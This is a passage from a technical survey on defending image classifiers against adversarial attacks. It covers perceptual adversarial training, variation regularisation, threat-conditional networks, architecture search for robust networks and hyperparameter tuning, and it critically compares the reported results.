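Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the list of attacks with a single rule, that the attacker may make any change a person wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute that set exactly. They approximated it with LPIPS, a distance that measures how differently a neural network responds to two pictures:

1. Run both pictures through the network and record the output of each layer.
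2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of channel values to length one.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the values into one long list $\phi(x)$ and take the straight-line distance between the two lists.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is then ordinary adversarial training with a different limit:

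$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big],\qquad d(x',x)=\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2.$$

The difficulty is the projection. Clipping is enough for an $\ell_\infty$ limit, but there is no such shortcut for a distance that depends on a whole network. The attack therefore subtracts a penalty for going over the limit, and maximises

$$L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x',x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

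The full attack, called LPA, tries different values of $\lambda$ and makes sure the final picture is within the limit. The version for training skips both steps, so it is faster but sometimes exceeds the limit. The defender can compute the distance with the network being trained (self-bounded PAT) or with a separate one. Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet, an older image classifier, as the separate network.

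In a test of the distance, people saw an original picture and an attacked one for a second each and said whether the two were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the average AlexNet distance correlated closely with how often people noticed a difference ($r=0.94$). This supports using the distance to compare attacks, though a correlation between averages doesn't show that one limit suits every picture. Pixel norms gave very different distances to changes that were about equally visible, so an $\ell_2$ limit large enough to cover them all would be too large to train with.

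PAT did well on CIFAR-10 against four attacks that it had never trained on. The $\ell_2$ limit here is 1, twice the usual one:

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | StAdv | ReColor | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| One of the four at random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 23.4% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
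| AVG of the four | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| MAX of the four | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Self-bounded PAT matched the union accuracy of MAX, which trained on all four attacks. Both versions of PAT beat networks trained specifically against ReColor, and the AlexNet version also beat those trained against StAdv. On 100 ImageNet classes, self-bounded PAT reached 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for $\ell_2$ training, but its clean accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

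The result for random sampling is puzzling, since Dai and colleagues' 2025 study of updates reached 30.76% union accuracy by training on randomly chosen attacks of the same four types. The larger $\ell_2$ limit can't fully explain the difference, because Laidlaw and colleagues' network scored only 1.2% under StAdv, one of the attacks it was trained on. Random sampling may therefore be a stronger competitor to PAT than the table suggests.

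PAT relies on future attacks being imperceptible and on LPIPS measuring them as small changes. Its claimed robustness does not cover visible changes, such as a printed patch stuck on an object. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, also question how new the test attacks were. PAT's perceptual limit already allows many of the changes those attacks make, so its training covered much of the same range without running the attacks themselves.

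PAT doesn't fully protect even that region. The AlexNet version was trained with a limit of 1, but LPA with a limit of 0.5 still cut its accuracy to 9.8%.

### Penalising variation

Dai and colleagues reserve the word "unforeseen" for attackers who can do everything the training attack can and more. Their 2022 defence, variation regularisation, is an earlier form of the penalty later used in updates. Let $h(x)$ be the features that a network computes from a picture, and $N(x)$ the set of altered pictures that a threat model allows. The variation is

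$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big],$$

the furthest apart that two allowed versions of the same picture can be, averaged over pictures. The later penalty measures the furthest distance from the unaltered picture instead. For any one picture, the two measures differ by at most a factor of two, because two versions that are each within a distance $s$ of the original can't be more than $2s$ apart.

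If the loss and the final classification step change smoothly, the expected loss under an unknown attack $T$ exceeds the loss under the training attack $S$ by at most a constant times $V(h,T)$. The defender can't measure $V(h,T)$ without knowing $T$. The theory therefore assumes an expansion function, a rule $s$ that limits the unknown variation in terms of the known one:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big),$$

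where $s$ shrinks to zero as its input does. For linear features such a rule exists between norms. If $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5 give a variation of 3, changes of up to 1 give a variation of 6. But if $S$ allows no changes at all, every network has zero variation under $S$ and may still vary greatly under $T$, so no rule can connect the two.

The assumption is that a network whose features are steady under the known attack will also be fairly steady under future ones. Dai and colleagues checked this on 315 saved networks for each training norm and found that a straight line with a modest slope bounded the variation under unknown attacks. But they tested only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether an expansion function exists for neural networks in general.

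The training objective adds the variation to the adversarial loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

In the main experiments the features were the class scores. The CIFAR-10 results below count a picture as correct under StAdv only if the network also withstands the training attack. The union covers the training attack, StAdv, ReColor and larger $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes:

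| Training attack | $\lambda$ | Unaltered | Training attack | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 0 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| $\ell_2$ | 1 | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |

The largest gain was against StAdv, the attack for which theoretical support is weakest. Union accuracy remains low. On CIFAR-100, it rose only from 0.40% to 3.11% with $\ell_2$ training.

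Variation regularisation worked much better when combined with PAT. With AlexNet and a perceptual limit of 0.5, the penalty raised union accuracy over PAT's four attacks from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. This nearly matches the union accuracy of the AlexNet version in the earlier table, and clean accuracy is more than 13 points higher. However, halving the penalty's weight reduced union accuracy to 3.7%. A defender would therefore need some varied attacks to choose the weight, even though training uses only one.

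### Several strengths of one attack

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a single model for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of different sizes. This differs from covering several families of attack, because a network that withstands all $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255 also withstands the smaller ones but may not withstand warping. But training at 8/255 lowers accuracy on unaltered and slightly altered pictures, and Hou and Liu aimed to avoid that loss.

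Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) takes the attack's size $\varepsilon$ as a second input. It converts $\varepsilon$ into a list of sines and cosines, and a small network turns these into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network:

$$\text{adjusted features}=(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\varepsilon).$$

Here $F(x)$ is a layer's output, $\Gamma$ and $B$ are the learned adjustments, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. During training, the defender picks $\varepsilon$ at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, attacks with that limit, and gives the model that value as an input. In the main CIFAR-10 run, the defender picked zero with probability 3/7 and each other value with probability 1/7.

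The table compares TCN with five specialists, each tested at the level on which it trained:

| Test | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 20-step PGD | 95.09% | 86.80% | 79.28% | 65.51% | 43.10% |
| TCN, 20-step PGD | 93.85% | 87.46% | 80.49% | 66.36% | 45.16% |
| Specialists, AutoAttack | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| TCN, AutoAttack | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

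Under PGD, TCN averages 74.66% across the five levels, slightly more than the specialists. An ensemble with five times as many weights averages 65.14%. Hou and Liu say that TCN also matches or beats the best specialist under AutoAttack, but in their own results it is six points behind at 8/255, and 13 points behind with a larger network (24.47% against 37.51%). TCN also scores about 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD at that level, compared with 12 points lower for the specialist, so the PGD results probably overstate its robustness.

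A larger practical problem is that the defender doesn't know the attacker's limit. If the model is set for no attack and the attacker uses 8/255, PGD accuracy is 11.68%. Always setting it for 8/255 is safer and gives an average of 73.14%, still above the 71.23% of an ordinary network trained on random levels. Hou and Liu leave detecting the true level to future work. They also tested levels that were missing from training, such as 5/255 and 7/255, and TCN beat the specialists there too. But those levels are within the 8/255 limit used in training, so the test doesn't show how TCN handles larger changes or other families of attack.

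### The price in passes and clean accuracy

The pass counts below assume ten-step attacks and, for AVG, MAX and MSD, three norms. Training against one attack takes 11 passes per weight update. A forward run is a pass without the backward half. The last two columns give clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each method and for the same network trained against one attack:

| Training | Passes per weight update | Clean accuracy | One attack only |
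|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 33 | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| MAX | 31, plus 3 forward runs | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| MSD | 11, plus 30 forward runs | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 11, plus 1 forward run | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 11, plus about 10 through AlexNet | 71.6% | 86.8% |
| Variation penalty, $\ell_2$ | 33 | 85.2% | 88.5% |
| Variation penalty, $\ell_\infty$ | 33 | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| TCN, told the true level | 6.7 on average | 93.9% | 84.1% |

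The variation penalty triples the passes because the defender has to attack two more copies of each picture and then train on them. TCN needs fewer passes than ordinary adversarial training because three-sevenths of its training uses no attack.

Tramèr and Boneh report that training with AVG or MAX to resist several attacks usually adds 5% to 10% to the error, compared with training against only one. Computation also grows with each added attack, which they call an open problem. They doubt that free training's savings would carry over easily, since some attacks, such as rotations, don't use PGD.

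Maini and colleagues say that their methods have the same computational complexity as standard adversarial training. That is true of the number of gradients in MSD, but MSD also needs extra forward runs. Their CIFAR-10 attack had 50 steps, so each weight update took 51 passes and 150 forward runs. If a forward run takes half as long as a pass, that equals 126 passes, not much less than the roughly 142 for their version of MAX. A better argument for MSD is that it needs less tuning, because avoiding several failed runs saves far more computation than cutting a few passes from each update. On MNIST they tried many combinations of step sizes, and MSD exceeded 50% union accuracy in about 40% of them, whereas MAX exceeded even 40% in only a tenth.

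In response to the objection about time, Laidlaw and colleagues report that PAT is nearly as fast as ordinary adversarial training and takes a quarter as long as AVG or MAX with four attacks. On clean accuracy, they compare the AlexNet version with manifold regularisation, a defence without adversarial training that had similar clean accuracy (72.1%) but a union accuracy of only 21.2%.

Dai and colleagues concede that variation regularisation increases computation and lowers clean accuracy. They suspect that the penalty makes the decision boundary too smooth to fit some pictures, and they hope that better and faster adversarial training will reduce both problems. Once trained, Hou and Liu's TCN has 4.6% more weights than the standard network and needs about 0.1% more computation to classify a picture. Keeping a specialist for each level would multiply the storage by the number of levels.

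## Automated search for robust architectures

The methods described so far change how a defender trains a network but not its architecture. Architecture matters too, as Mądry and colleagues' failures with small networks suggested. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) argues more generally that the architecture limits what adversarial training can achieve, because training only adjusts the weights on connections the designer has already chosen. If some architectures are easier to make robust than others, a search algorithm might find them, and defenders could reuse them in later training runs.

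### An evolutionary search with five attacks

Liu and Jin (2021), in *Multi-objective Search of Robust Neural Architectures against Multiple Types of Adversarial Attacks*, searched for networks that resist several attacks, reasoning that nobody can predict which attack a model will face. They built each network from two kinds of cell, small blocks of operations that repeat throughout the network. Each node in a cell takes two inputs from earlier nodes, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the results.

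Four numbers describe a node: an operation and a source for each of its two inputs. For example, (0, 0) and (5, 1) mean "apply operation 0, a max pooling, to node 0, apply operation 5, a type of convolution, to node 1, and add the results". With four nodes in each of the two cells, a list of 32 numbers describes the whole network. The algorithm works on these lists:

1. Start with 30 random lists.
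2. Make 30 new lists by mixing pairs of existing ones and changing a few numbers at random.
3. Build each new network and train it for 15 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using random-start FGSM.
4. Measure its error on 2,000 other pictures, first unaltered and then under one attack drawn at random from a set of five.
5. Pool the old and new networks, keep the best 30, and go back to step 2, for 50 generations in all.

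Drawing one attack per network saves the time of running all five, but the resulting errors aren't comparable, because some attacks are stronger than others. Liu and Jin therefore began by training 18 hand-designed networks and recording the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of their errors under each attack $i$. A candidate's robustness score is

$$f_2=\frac{\text{err}_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

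where lower is better. Suppose the 18 networks averaged 60% error under FGSM with a standard deviation of 4 points, and 64% under PGD with a standard deviation of 3. A candidate with 58% error under FGSM scores −0.5. A candidate with 61% error under PGD scores −1, so it ranks as more robust despite its higher error. The draw still adds some luck, since a network may happen to get the attack it resists best.

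"Best" in step 5 depends on two objectives, clean error and the robustness score, and lower is better for both. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Suppose network A has 16% clean error and a score of −0.5, B has 17% and −0.8, and C has 18% and −0.6. B dominates C, but neither A nor B dominates the other, so A and B form the non-dominated set. The algorithm keeps non-dominated networks first and, among networks of equal rank, prefers those that differ most from their neighbours. According to the survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the main reason for this approach is that the defender doesn't have to decide in advance how much clean accuracy to give up for a point of robustness.

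After the search had tried 1,500 networks, Liu and Jin trained the non-dominated ones on all 50,000 training pictures for 30 epochs. At two passes per picture, each candidate took 300,000 passes and each final run took 3 million, so the search needed about as many passes as 150 final runs.

### Five attacks from one family

The search on CIFAR-10 produced four non-dominated networks. The table shows the most and least robust of them, alongside the most robust network from a search that used only FGSM and the best network from a search that ignored robustness. All had the same final training.

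| Search | Unaltered | FGSM | Random-start FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | BIM | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks, most robust | 84.10% | 42.55% | 40.11% | 39.71% | 74.40% | 45.02% |
| Five attacks, least robust | 83.29% | 38.55% | 36.59% | 36.21% | 73.56% | 40.93% |
| FGSM only | 83.32% | 40.72% | 38.26% | 37.90% | 73.68% | 43.38% |
| Clean accuracy only | 83.58% | 39.47% | 37.39% | 36.97% | 73.58% | 42.14% |

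The best network gained 2.7 points under PGD over the one from the clean-accuracy search. On CIFAR-100, its advantage under PGD was 1.7 points. But the least robust of the four did worse than the clean-accuracy network in every column, so the search's scores weren't a reliable guide to which networks would do well after full training.

All five attacks move pixel values in the direction given by the sign of a gradient, within a limit on the change to any single value. BIM is PGD without the random start, and the transferred attack is FGSM computed on a different network, VGG-19. Because all five search the same $\ell_\infty$ region, good results against them are not evidence of robustness to warping, colour shifts or even $\ell_1$ changes. Liu and Jin left out one stronger attack because it took too long and reduced the accuracy of almost every network to zero.

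The BIM column also looks wrong. BIM and PGD had the same perturbation limit, step size and number of steps, yet accuracy was about 35 points higher under BIM. PGD's random start can't plausibly account for that gap. BIM may have run with a smaller limit than the paper lists.

Liu and Jin report a much larger gain after 200 epochs of training. Their best network reached 58.41% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 48.43% for a standard 18-layer residual network, a hand-designed type whose connections skip over layers. This result calls for caution because the searched network's accuracy was only one point lower under 50-step PGD than under FGSM, whereas the residual network's fell by seven points. The searched network may be that steady, or its gradients may be giving PGD poor directions. A test with AutoAttack could have checked this. The comparison with a wide residual network is also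 doubtful. Its scores under FGSM and under 20-step and 50-step PGD match, to two decimal places, those an earlier paper gives for a different wide network under FGSM and under 20-step and 100-step PGD. Those scores probably didn't come from the same training recipe as the searched network's.

### Scoring candidates with less training

Liu and Jin acknowledged that training every candidate made their search slow. *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), another survey, lists three common ways to avoid fully training each candidate: sharing weights between candidates, predicting scores with a second model, and computing a score from an untrained network.

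In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained one large network, called a supernet, that contains every candidate architecture and whose weights the candidates share. Each cell has 14 possible connections, and each connection can carry a convolution, an unchanged copy of its input, both or neither. This gives 28 on-off switches and about 268 million possible cells. For each batch, they turned off some switches at random, attacked the remaining smaller network with seven-step PGD, and updated only that network's weights. After training, any candidate can take its weights from the supernet.

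These inherited weights are a compromise between many layouts, so Guo and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned each of 1,000 sampled networks for three epochs before testing it, which greatly improved robust accuracy. The fine-tuning took 3,000 epochs in total, not counting the training of the supernet. Training every network for 200 epochs would have taken 200,000.

They also searched a larger space in which every cell can have its own layout, and added a quick filter to discard poor candidates before fine-tuning. The filter multiplies each input channel of a cell by each output channel and averages over the $h\times w$ positions in the feature map:

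$$G_l(x)=\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{s,t}F^{\text{in}}_{l,s,t}(x)\times F^{\text{out}}_{l,s,t}(x).$$

Here $l$ is the cell, and $F^{\text{in}}$ and $F^{\text{out}}$ are its inputs and outputs at position $(s,t)$. The defender computes $G_l$ for a clean picture and for its attacked version, and measures the distance between them. In a sample of 50 networks, larger distances in the deeper cells correlated with a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy, so the filter rejects networks with large distances.

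Weight sharing works only if candidates rank in the same order as they would after separate training. Guo and colleagues took that assumption from earlier work on architecture search. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) trained a supernet with more than $10^{19}$ possible networks by random sampling, then tested 2,000 of these networks. With the shared weights, most were far less accurate and less robust than a separately trained 50-layer residual network, and even the most accurate was about 13% behind it in clean accuracy. To fix this, they vary the width of the sampled networks first, then the depth as well, and finally the number of channels inside each block, while training the smaller networks to imitate the largest.

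Mousavi and colleagues then trained a second model to predict accuracy and robustness from a network's layout, with a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. That is precise enough to separate good layouts from bad ones, but not to choose between two that differ by half a point. *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) combined both ideas to speed up the evolutionary search. Candidates take their weights from a PGD-trained supernet, and the algorithm scores them on part of the validation set. A separate model, trained on scores from the full set, predicts each candidate's full-set score, which the search uses as an additional objective.

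A search that scores candidates at one attack strength may choose an architecture that does badly at others. Suppose network A scores 70% at 2/255 and 45% at 8/255, while network B scores 76% and 44%. A search at 8/255 alone picks A, although B is only 1 point worse there and 6 points better at 2/255. *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) scores each candidate at many strengths, using an estimator instead of running a separate attack at each one. The paper reports about 40% less search time than with the straightforward approach, better overall robustness and little loss of clean accuracy.

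CRoZe, the method in *Generalizable Lightweight Proxy for Robust NAS against Diverse Perturbations* (2023), uses the least computation of all. It scores a network before any training by measuring how consistent its features, parameters and gradients are between clean and perturbed images. It is designed to find architectures that resist natural corruptions as well as attacks. The defender still has to generate perturbed images, but doesn't need a supernet. However, consistency in an untrained network may not predict robustness after adversarial training, which changes every weight.

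A fast search can also fail to find robust networks. Liu and colleagues cite E2RNAS, a search that took less than a GPU-day and found networks with only 6% to 11% accuracy under PGD.

### Evolution without adversarial training

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, object to adversarial training during the search because it hides how much of a candidate's robustness comes from its layout. They used standard training instead and looked for layouts that still resist attacks. An earlier paper, *On Adversarial Robustness*, claimed that complex layouts can provide robustness without adversarial training, but Liu and Jin replied that none of its models performed well under strong attacks.

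The NERO-Net search starts from NSGA-Net, a small network that an earlier evolutionary search had found, and changes its layers, connections and training settings. In each of 100 generations it makes four altered copies of the current best network and trains each for 10 to 30 minutes. Let $C$ be a candidate's clean accuracy and $A$ the share of its correctly classified pictures that it still gets right under FGSM. Its score is

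$$F=\frac{17\,CA}{C+16A},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad\frac1F=\frac{1}{17}\cdot\frac1A+\frac{16}{17}\cdot\frac1C.$$

Clean accuracy gets sixteen times the weight of robustness, but a very small $A$ still makes the score low. With $C=0.87$, $F$ is about 0.80 when $A$ is 0.33 and about 0.14 when $A$ is 0.01.

Because $A$ counts only pictures that the network classifies correctly before an attack, early searches tended towards networks that gave nearly every picture the same label. A network that labels every picture "cat" has 10% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but no attack can change its output, so $A$ is 100%. Valentim and colleagues now penalise any candidate that assigns the same class to more than 90% of pictures. They also score candidates by clean accuracy alone until the population's average clean accuracy reaches 80%.

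They used FGSM knowing that it overstates robustness. Under a stronger attack, almost every ordinarily trained network would score near zero, and the search couldn't tell the candidates apart. They then trained the best network and NSGA-Net more fully, both with and without adversarial training. The robust accuracies below, like $A$, count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack:

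| Network | Training | Unaltered | FGSM | $\ell_\infty$ PGD, 20 steps | $\ell_\infty$ AutoAttack | $\ell_2$ AutoAttack (two of four attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSGA-Net | Ordinary | 95.55% | 39.73% | 0.00% | – | – |
| NERO-Net | Ordinary | 93.47% | 47.88% | 0.13% | – | – |
| NSGA-Net | Adversarial | 84.89% | 64.93% | 50.75% | 47.13% | 60.79% |
| NERO-Net | Adversarial | 84.08% | 60.09% | 44.69% | 40.40% | 70.98% |

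The evolved layout gives almost no protection on its own, and 20-step PGD defeats it on nearly every image. The search's score also failed to predict which network would be more robust after adversarial training. NERO-Net beat NSGA-Net by eight points under FGSM after ordinary training, but after adversarial training it scored lower under all three $\ell_\infty$ attacks, despite having about eight times as many weights (26.72 million against 3.37 million). On the full test set, NERO-Net scored 33.96% under AutoAttack and NSGA-Net about 40%.

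Valentim and colleagues suggest that the larger network needed more training and different settings. That is possible, but they haven't yet tested it with adversarial training. They also point out that NERO-Net led by about ten points on the $\ell_2$ attack, although the search had never used one. This is a real advantage, but it comes from one evolved network, so it could be due to that network's layout and not to the search in general.

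### Layout compared with size, data and training

The clearest evidence for layout comes from Guo and colleagues, who trained their searched networks (RobNets) and several hand-designed ones with the same seven-step PGD recipe on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Weights | Unaltered | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual | 11.17 million | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| Wide residual | 36.48 million | 86.43% | 46.90% |
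| DenseNet-121 | 6.95 million | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-large | 6.89 million | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large, enlarged | 33.42 million | 85.69% | 50.26% |
| RobNet-free | 5.49 million | 82.79% | 52.57% |

DenseNet is a hand-designed network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. RobNet-large, at almost the same size, had 1.8 points higher robust accuracy than DenseNet but about four points lower clean accuracy. RobNet-free, whose cells can all differ, had 5.1 points higher robust accuracy than DenseNet, with the same clean accuracy and fewer weights. Making RobNet-large nearly five times bigger added only one point of robust accuracy, though it raised clean accuracy by seven. On the same data and recipe, a good layout improved robustness more than extra size did. The robust accuracy figures all come from PGD, and they might shrink or change order under AutoAttack.

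The 1,000 networks sampled from the supernet averaged 50.3% robust accuracy. Most were close to that average, which is near the top of the range, but many were far worse, so a poor layout can do considerable harm. Guo and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the best 300 networks from the worst 300 using their 28 switches. It was right 98.7% of the time on those same networks, and nearly all its weights were positive, meaning that networks with more connections turned on tended to be more robust.

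Part of that effect may come from size, since every added convolution also adds weights. Guo and colleagues partly controlled for this by grouping networks by their number of convolutions. In the groups with few or a moderate number, robust accuracy was higher when more of the convolutions lay between neighbouring nodes. A designer could apply this simple rule without any search. Hand analysis has produced other rules. For example, Valentim and colleagues cite a study of wide residual networks which suggested that making the last stage narrower and shallower can improve robustness.

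Comparing more networks would give firmer answers. Jung and colleagues added robustness scores to NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of small networks from one cell-based search space, so researchers can look up an architecture's robustness without training it. But Valentim and colleagues note that these networks had only standard training. The two networks they compared swapped rank after adversarial training, so rankings from this dataset may not hold for adversarially trained models.

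Changes to the training recipe can gain about as much as the search did. Gupta and colleagues gained 4.4 points on a wide network by delaying the attacks and stopping early, close to RobNet-free's 5.1. Liu and Jin themselves cite a study that found almost none of the recent changes to PGD training did better than a simple learning-rate schedule with early stopping. A fair test of a new architecture would therefore train both it and the plain network with the best available schedule.

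Larger gains have come from more data and compute. AdvXL made its 11.4-point gain on ImageNet with standard vision transformers, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is almost 23 points ahead of RobNet-free, even though it was tested against the stronger AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* recommends growing the model and the dataset together, which may explain why enlarging RobNet-large without adding data helped so little. Architecture search can be combined with a larger dataset, but a five-point advantage on 50,000 images might not hold at a much larger scale.

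Search is hard to justify for a defender who needs only one model. Liu and Jin's search took roughly as many passes as 22 of their 200-epoch runs, counting two passes per picture, and that compute could train a bigger plain network on more data. Search is easier to justify if many models reuse the layout it finds. Guo and colleagues trained RobNet-free, a layout found on CIFAR-10, on other datasets. It beat a 50-layer residual network by 8.4 points on photographs of house numbers, but by only 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

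## Automated search for training settings and training attacks

A defender who has chosen an architecture still has to choose the training settings, such as the learning rate, and the attack to train against. Search algorithms can make these choices as well.

### Settings for adversarial training

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) studied two of the settings that adversarial training has and ordinary training lacks: the limit on the training attack and the share of pictures in each batch that the defender attacks. They trained models with 50 combinations of these settings on MNIST and 50 on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Robust accuracy on SVHN had several peaks and valleys across the combinations, and the best range of settings was different on MNIST. They concluded that no single choice of settings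 works well everywhere.

The most robust combination can lose a lot of clean accuracy. On SVHN, a search over 50 combinations selected one with 40.0% robust accuracy but only 70.9% clean accuracy, compared with 99.3% clean accuracy after ordinary training. When Duesterwald and colleagues rejected any combination that lost more than 14 points of clean accuracy, the search found one with 38.3% robust and 85.6% clean accuracy.

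Some settings carry over between datasets. *Generalist++* (2025) reports good results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with values tuned on CIFAR-10, with little or no further tuning. Those values control that method's own mixing procedure, so the result doesn't contradict Duesterwald and colleagues. But it suggests trying old values before starting a new search.

In the largest study of these settings, *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested 19,208 configurations using a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, an 18-layer one on SVHN, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. This took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or nearly six years on one GPU.

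Their training usually starts with ordinary epochs and adds attacks later, as in Gupta and colleagues' delayed training. They asked whether the two phases should have different learning rates, momentum and batch sizes. Separate settings increase the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. The best configuration with separate settings averaged about 5% less adversarial error than the best with shared settings. This is a relative reduction, so an error of 50% would fall to 47.5%. The paper also reports reductions of up to 43%, but that comparison includes poor settings for the ordinary phase.

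### Cheap attacks as a proxy

To avoid running 20-step PGD for every configuration, Mendes and colleagues tested whether training with a weaker attack could show which ones would do well with 20 steps. The table gives the correlation between the errors with the weaker attack and those with 20-step PGD:

| Dataset | PGD, 5 or 10 steps | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | above 95% | above 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | above 80%, usually above 90% | above 90% |
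| SVHN | above 80%, usually above 90% | about 70% at a limit of 4/255, as low as 53% at 8/255 |

FGSM is least reliable at larger limits, where training with it can collapse. On ImageNet, FGSM cut the median training time by 54%, compared with 42% for five-step PGD. The savings are smaller than expected from the number of steps because many configurations attack only some of the pictures, or only in some epochs.

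An invented example shows how a weak correlation can mislead a search. Five configurations have these adversarial errors, where lower is better:

| Configuration | 20-step PGD | Strong proxy | Weak proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44% | 39% |
| B | 52% | 45% | 39% |
| C | 54% | 49% | 40% |
| D | 56% | 50% | 37% |
| E | 58% | 52% | 45% |

The strong proxy has a correlation of 0.98 with the 20-step results and ranks A, the best configuration, first. The weak proxy has a correlation of 0.53 and ranks D first, which is six points worse than A, though it correctly ranks E last. A defender could therefore use the weak proxy to shortlist D, A and B, train only those with 20-step PGD, and find A with three full runs instead of five.

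Mendes and colleagues combined cheap and full runs in a more flexible way. They used taKG, an optimiser that builds a statistical model of the results so far. For each new trial, taKG chooses a configuration and also how much computation to spend on it, weighing the expected information against the time. Earlier work had let it vary things like the number of epochs, and Mendes and colleagues added the number of attack steps. The searches minimised the average of clean error and error under PGD. The table shows how many times faster the new version found a configuration as good as each alternative's final choice:

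| Alternative | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| taKG, varying only the epochs | 2.1 | 1.28 |
| HyperBand | 3.7 | 1.97 |
| Bayesian optimisation, full runs only | 5.4 | 2.45 |

HyperBand starts many configurations on short runs and gives longer runs only to the best. Bayesian optimisation uses a statistical model to choose trials, but here it trained every configuration in full. On CIFAR-10, the new version took 22 hours to match what taKG with epochs alone found in 32 hours.

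The speed-up was largest on SVHN, where the proxy was weakest, so a search can evidently benefit from a poor proxy if it also checks promising configurations with the full attack. But reducing only the attack steps worked less well than reducing only the epochs, so it is best to combine the proxy with shorter runs.

### Two attackers who need different settings

Ordinary training settings can also affect robustness. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) considered two kinds of attackers who can't see the model's weights. A transfer attacker makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they fool the target, while a query attacker sends inputs to the target and learns from its outputs. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and raising it improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

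Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that a higher learning rate tends to produce a smoother model, whose loss changes more gradually with the input, so a query attacker needs a larger change to fool it. But substitute models are usually smooth too, so attacks on them transfer more easily to a smooth target. They therefore searched over learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for finding good compromises between objectives. They report settings that improved protection against both attackers and compared well with adversarial training. The search doesn't address the white-box attacks used in most of the other experiments, and both attackers look for small changes within a norm limit.

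### A pipeline that hardens the finished model

Rawat, Sinn and Buesser (2021) of IBM took a simpler approach to automation in *Automated Robustness with Adversarial Training as a Post-Processing Step*. Their pipeline uses an evolutionary search to find an architecture with good clean accuracy and starts adversarial training only after the search has finished, which avoids attacking every candidate.

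The adversarial training then follows a fixed schedule:

1. Start with a limit of 1 brightness level and 30-step PGD.
2. Gradually raise the share of attacked pictures in each batch from zero to one half.
3. Double the limit and repeat, up to a limit of 16.

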